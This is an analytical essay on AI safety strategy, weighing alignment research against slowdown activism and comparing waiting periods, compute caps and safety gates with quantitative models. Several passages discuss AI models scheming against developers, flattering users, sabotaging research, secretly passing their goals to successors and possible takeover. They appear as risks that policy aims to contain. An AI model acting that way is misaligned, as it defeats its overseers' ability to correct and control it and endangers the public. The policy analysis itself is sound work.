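cousin_it thinks activism for a slowdown gets too little support, because AI companies move faster than society does, and would shift some money towards it. cousin_it's example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without ever working on car technology. But Nader could campaign for seat belts because engineers had already invented them. His success is a good precedent for making companies adopt existing safeguards, and a weaker one for a slowdown intended to give researchers time to invent new ones.

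Herd thinks the answer depends on the project and that general arguments can't settle it. Herd built simple mathematical models and shared a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. In Herd's view, the most important unknown is whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman systems, a question people currently judge mostly by intuition. If the results carry over, alignment work can be worth doing even when it gives people a good deal of reassurance and helps advance capabilities, but if they don't, the harm from even a small acceleration outweighs the benefit.

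According to the exchange, some alignment work may do net harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, but holding back such work until the last minute so that warning shots can happen is like playing chicken with the headlights off. Ideally, fewer than 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would resign in public protest, and a larger share of capability researchers would. If everyone who was worried left, only optimists would remain to make decisions. The conclusion was to work urgently on both alignment and a slowdown, and on better models for choosing between them.

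Halberstadt adds that a company will fill an empty alignment job with somebody equally talented, who may prefer research that gets the current model released. The commenter RationalElf replies that some of these jobs stay empty for lack of strong candidates. RationalElf also argues that if replacements were just as good, worried researchers would be free to do more valuable work outside the companies, for example at METR.

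### Choosing projects

In Carlsmith's simplified model, a project helps if it speeds up safety progress more than it speeds up capabilities. In the earlier example, the margin between the safety range and capabilities lasted two years. A project that added 0.5 to the yearly growth of the safety range and 0.2 to the yearly growth of capabilities would make the margin last nearly three months longer. If the project instead added 0.2 to the safety range and 0.5 to capabilities, the margin would run out about two months sooner.

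Nobody can measure these effects directly, but funders can ask whether a problem is likely to shrink as models improve. In the 2024 study, flattery and knowledge of weapons increased with capability, so they were good targets for safety research. Filtering weapons protocols out of training data meets this standard especially well because it removes a dangerous ability without improving the product.

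Researchers can also apply a new method to one fixed model and measure safety and capability before and after. This prevents a company from presenting a bigger model as a safer one. But RLHF might well have passed this test. Christiano had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's models with and without it, while the critic thought it determined whether a chatbot could be sold at all. Funders should therefore also ask whether a method removes an obstacle to selling AI. If it does, they can leave it to the companies.

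Even careful people can disagree in advance about a project's effects. Some researchers want to make AI better at conceptual reasoning, the philosophical thinking needed when no experiment or proof can settle a question. Much of alignment research depends on this kind of reasoning, and AI is weak at it. The proposal's supporters admit that better reasoning could also help models scheme against their developers, but they expect it to help safety more. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that it would help scheming more. In williawa's view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming.

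A funder could pay for a small trial on a model too weak to do much damage, and test the model for both scheming and better research. But a weak model might show neither, just as debate had little effect on the models Christiano had planned it for.

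## Could slowing AI and funding safeguards be combined?

A rule that moved an AI company's chips from capability research to safety research could both slow AI and improve safeguards. The main proposals from late 2026 rely on waiting periods, compute caps or safety gates. A waiting period keeps a new model out of capability research for weeks or months. A compute cap limits the computing power a company can use for that research. A safety gate blocks a model until its safeguards match its abilities.

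Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, even if nobody has worked out a good method. Without one, they may shut down a lab or two, ban new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. Leicht adds that people who oppose detailed safety rules can still support slower progress, because it gives legislators and software defenders time to react and makes a drastic crackdown less likely.

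### Amodei's outline for a law

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlines a US law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would stop AI from improving itself too quickly. The fifth part is pacing more broadly. According to Lifland, Amodei thinks it is more promising to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements than to cap computing power.

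Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that state laws can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about state laws and liability but considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

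### Waiting periods

AI companies have used AI in their own research for years, for instance to write code that filters training data. Amodei doesn't object to that, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. It is hard to say where harmless help ends and recursive self-improvement begins, so a waiting period would be based on the model's age. A company that trained a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to make future frontier models more capable for the first 60 to 90 days after training. A government agency could later make the period much longer.

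Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before its best model can be used for research aimed at improving capabilities. Safety researchers can use the model in the meantime. The wait could get longer over time, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time this would buy.

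| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei would apply the rule only to significantly better models. The 14-day estimates assume that the company keeps waiting for as long as AI is taking over its research. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges.

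Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the main stage of training, postpones dangerous capabilities by less, only an estimated two to three days under the same model, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can use any new discoveries.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, more than twice the length of the wait, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

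The total time lost can exceed a single wait because each generation of models adds to it. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do work that would take 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations, they lose 120 days. If research stopped completely during each wait, they would lose 360 days.

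Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it.

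Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog. Amodei's first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the second, Häggström thinks 85 is closer, and wants the car to stop. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks, even if research stopped during all of them. This is a good objection to a 14-day wait, but a law could require a longer one.

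Waiting periods also have advantages that these estimates leave out. A company might release a model to the public before using it for research, so outsiders could find its faults before it helped to build the next one. The wait also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

The rule also slows research most when AI is speeding it up the most. If each new model tripled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 40 days per generation instead of 20. If new models hardly helped, the wait would cause almost no delay, so people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself have little reason to object.

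To enforce the rule, auditors would have to inspect a new model's work and decide whether it counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. Safety researchers would then lose their head start with the new model. A company might also improve its models in many small steps, so that no new model counts as "significantly" more capable.

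### Caps on computing power

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how long it took. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

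Dean and Larsen illustrate how a company's computing power might shift.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that guard against misuse | 4% | 11% |

In this illustration, non-capability research gets nearly three times as much computing power without any new donations. The company also earns more from customers, so the cap costs it less than leaving the chips idle would.

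Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more lasting, such as an international agreement.

A cap on the percentage of computing power used for capability research gets looser as the company buys more chips. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months and it cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of the total, that research will have as much computing power as before after about 13 months. Capping the research at a fixed amount avoids this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap of 10% of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026, or even zero.

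A constant percentage also slows AI too early. The AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI can do more of the safety research.

Caps are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, has suggested that Meta might shift computing power from research to serving customers. But Leicht thinks such limits would be fairly easy to game. For example, a company could have a customer use its models to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Companies could also generate a lot of data before the cap took effect, and researchers would still find ways to get more out of the same chips.

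### Blocking models without matching safeguards

A safety gate links restraint to safeguards most directly, because a company can continue only if its safeguards are good enough. The company writes a safety case, and outside auditors judge it. If they aren't convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run gate the best of its options. Companies would have a reason to choose safer designs, even slower or more expensive ones, and to pay for better monitoring. A gate also handles a problem that slowing research can't fix. If a company catches its model secretly trying to give the next model its own goals, the company needs to withdraw the model.

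The government could set a maximum risk for each company; the group gives about 1% a month as an example. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, their combined risk would be about 42%, which the group admits is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Westover argues that a gate would lead companies to wait too long before slowing down, and that they might then find it harder than expected. A gate also wouldn't address some other dangers, such as a company with poor security losing its algorithms to a hostile state before it builds any model that auditors would block. Rivals have little reason to trust a promise to stop later, but slowing down now would show that a company was serious. A company might also release fewer models, or avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, leaving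 the public less aware of what AI can do.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to let companies continue. Suppose they reject an unsafe model 60% of the time, and the company keeps rewriting its argument without improving the model. If each decision were independent, the company would have a 78% chance of getting official approval for the unsafe model within three attempts.

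Judgements like these also make favouritism easier. A government could be stricter with a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute cap that applies equally to everyone. The auditors could also be so cautious that a hostile country builds powerful AI first.

Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government this power rather than trust companies to judge their own work.

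Westover's objections are mostly to relying on a gate alone to slow AI. If companies also had to wait or limit their computing power, a weak gate could still catch the worst models without having to determine how fast all AI advances.

### Starting with the simplest rule

Leicht wants to combine input limits such as compute caps, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. The AI Futures Project would generally start with the rule that takes the least preparation. The simplest is a short pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The government could then require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%, or set an age limit on the models they use for AI research. Risk limits would come last, once there were enough competent assessors.

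Audited records of computing power would help with all of these. Without them, as Dean and Larsen point out, a company could follow a rule on most of its chips and break it on the ones it hides.

The United States probably could not slow down alone for long. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. An international agreement might add many more years, but would take longer to set up and need stronger checks.

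The group's members disagree about whether strict limits would help yet, but they are confident that limits should start by the time AI fully automates coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. All of them would start testing milder limits now, and they think the most useful trial would require companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research. Anthropic uses 6% of its research compute for safety, which is probably about 4% of its total compute, so even a 5% requirement would mean a small increase.

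### Gan's model of the trade-off

In Gan's model, a regulator decides whether one AI company's extra compute for safety research comes from capability research or from serving customers. The company initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The model covers the dangerous period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The regulator tries to make loss of control as unlikely as possible, but limits how much service customers lose and allows at most 12 months of delay.

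The pace of capability research is

pace = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

where *K* is the company's total computing power and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. *F* is the capability of its best model, and φ(*F*) shows how much that model helps with research. By the end of the period, research is ten times as fast as at the start with the same chips.

Because of the square root, extra chips bring diminishing returns. Half the chips give √0.5, or about 71%, of the speed. If the company's computing power never grew, the 18 months would become about 25.5 months.

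But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12. At full speed, the company accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83, units of research capacity in 18 months. At 71% of the pace, it matches that total when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or about 2.59, which takes about 22 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the end by only about four months, because the slower company has more chips by the later stages.

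The risk at any moment is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is state risk, which builds up every month because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. The second, *k*, is step risk, which comes with each gain in capability because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. *S* is safety knowledge, and every additional 0.69 units halves the remaining hazard.

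Slowing down adds months of state risk and doesn't change the total step risk, so it helps only by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before stronger models arrive. If safety research taught people nothing, moving chips to it from capability research would raise the total risk in this model. This is a strong argument for combining a slowdown with safety research, though its strength depends on how much of the danger comes from models already in use.

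### From 75% to 51%

Gan compares several ways of taking chips from customers while leaving capability research at 50%. In each, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed, no cost to customers) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then 5% | 52% |
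| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Safety research works better when it is done early, because it reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. Even the simple plan with one change gets nearly all of the benefit.

The 75% starting risk is an input taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best plan lowers it to 14%. Both reductions cut the total hazard over the period, *H*, by about half, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the risk starts at 75% and drops to 51%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it starts at 25%.

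That improvement is partly an input too. In the AI Futures Project's example, a system of safety cases lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how productive safety research is in the model. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the best plan would leave a risk of 58% instead of 51%. If it lowered the risk to 30%, the plan would leave 43%. So the model can show how much the timing matters if safety research works about that well, but not that moving chips to safety research would halve the danger.

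The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts, for example because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, a constant split with the same cost to customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, so a plan that looks good over 18 months may be hopeless over a longer period.

### Who should give up the chips?

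Taking chips from customers reduces their service now, while taking chips from capability research makes them wait longer for better models. It also delays the point when the company no longer needs those chips for capability research and may be able to give them to customers. Customers lose more from this delay if they could use many of those chips.

The table shows what happens when Gan moves one more percentage point of computing power to safety research, starting from the plan with 14.8% throughout. The numbers for service are on an arbitrary scale.

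| Source of the extra chips | Hazard removed | Service lost | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking chips from capability research removes about 25% more hazard than taking them from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to develop. But if customers could later use all the freed chips, the delay would deprive them of so much service that they would lose less if the chips were taken from them now.

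Customers alone should give up the chips if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after the dangerous period. If they could use less, capability research should give up some too. Customers have 35.2% in this plan, and the value of their service rises with the square root of their computing power, so going to 63.5% would raise that value by √(63.5 ÷ 35.2) − 1, or 34%. The rise would be 64% if customers could use all the freed chips, giving them 95% of the total, and 13% if they could use none and went back to 45%.

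The answer also depends on how many chips capability research uses to begin with. The larger its share, the less a cut of one percentage point slows it down. Once that share is above about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could later use every freed chip. (This 64% is a share for research during the dangerous period, while the 63.5% is a share for customers after it.)

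Anthropic's accounts suggest it is above this level, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, since Anthropic already cannot meet customer demand.

This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Free users and internal work could account for enough of the 73% to bring the true research share below 64%. The figure for 2025 is at least 62%, so it could be on either side of that threshold. The conclusion also depends on the square root in the pace equation. If halving the chips halved the pace, the break-even point would fall from 63.5% to 41%. With the original split, customers should then pay even if they could use none of the freed chips.

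The amount of safety research matters as well. If it required customers to give up more than about 30% of their service, they would have so few chips left that capability research should give up some too, even if customers could later use all the freed chips. In this model, an ambitious safety programme therefore needs some slowdown, while a modest one may not.

### Telling safety research from capability research

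Real regulators can't see exactly what every chip is doing, as Gan's regulator can. Anthropic plans and assesses its computing power as a single pool, and its 6% figure for safety research came from best-effort labels. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors. But it doesn't set a share of computing power for safety research or specify who should give up that computing power.

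Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what to count as capability research. Dean and Larsen's broad definition makes a cap harder to evade, but it would also force useful safety work with commercial side effects to compete for chips under the cap. Learning from human feedback would probably have had to compete in this way.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies know far more about their own projects than a regulator does. The group would therefore have auditors check whether a company publishes its safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of published experiments, which could make the research less relevant to their strongest models. Researchers could ask auditors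 to keep particular details secret.

Mixed research also makes it harder to choose the right amount of safety compute in advance. Gan considered a regulator who has to fix the split before learning which kinds of safety research work. Not knowing adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if safety research doesn't improve capabilities, but can add about six points if the research does, even with the smallest loss of service Gan tested. A regulator who knew about the spillover would have moved more chips to safety research.

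The AI Futures Project would start with a requirement of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. If the published work turned out to be mostly about safety, the government could raise the requirement towards 25%.
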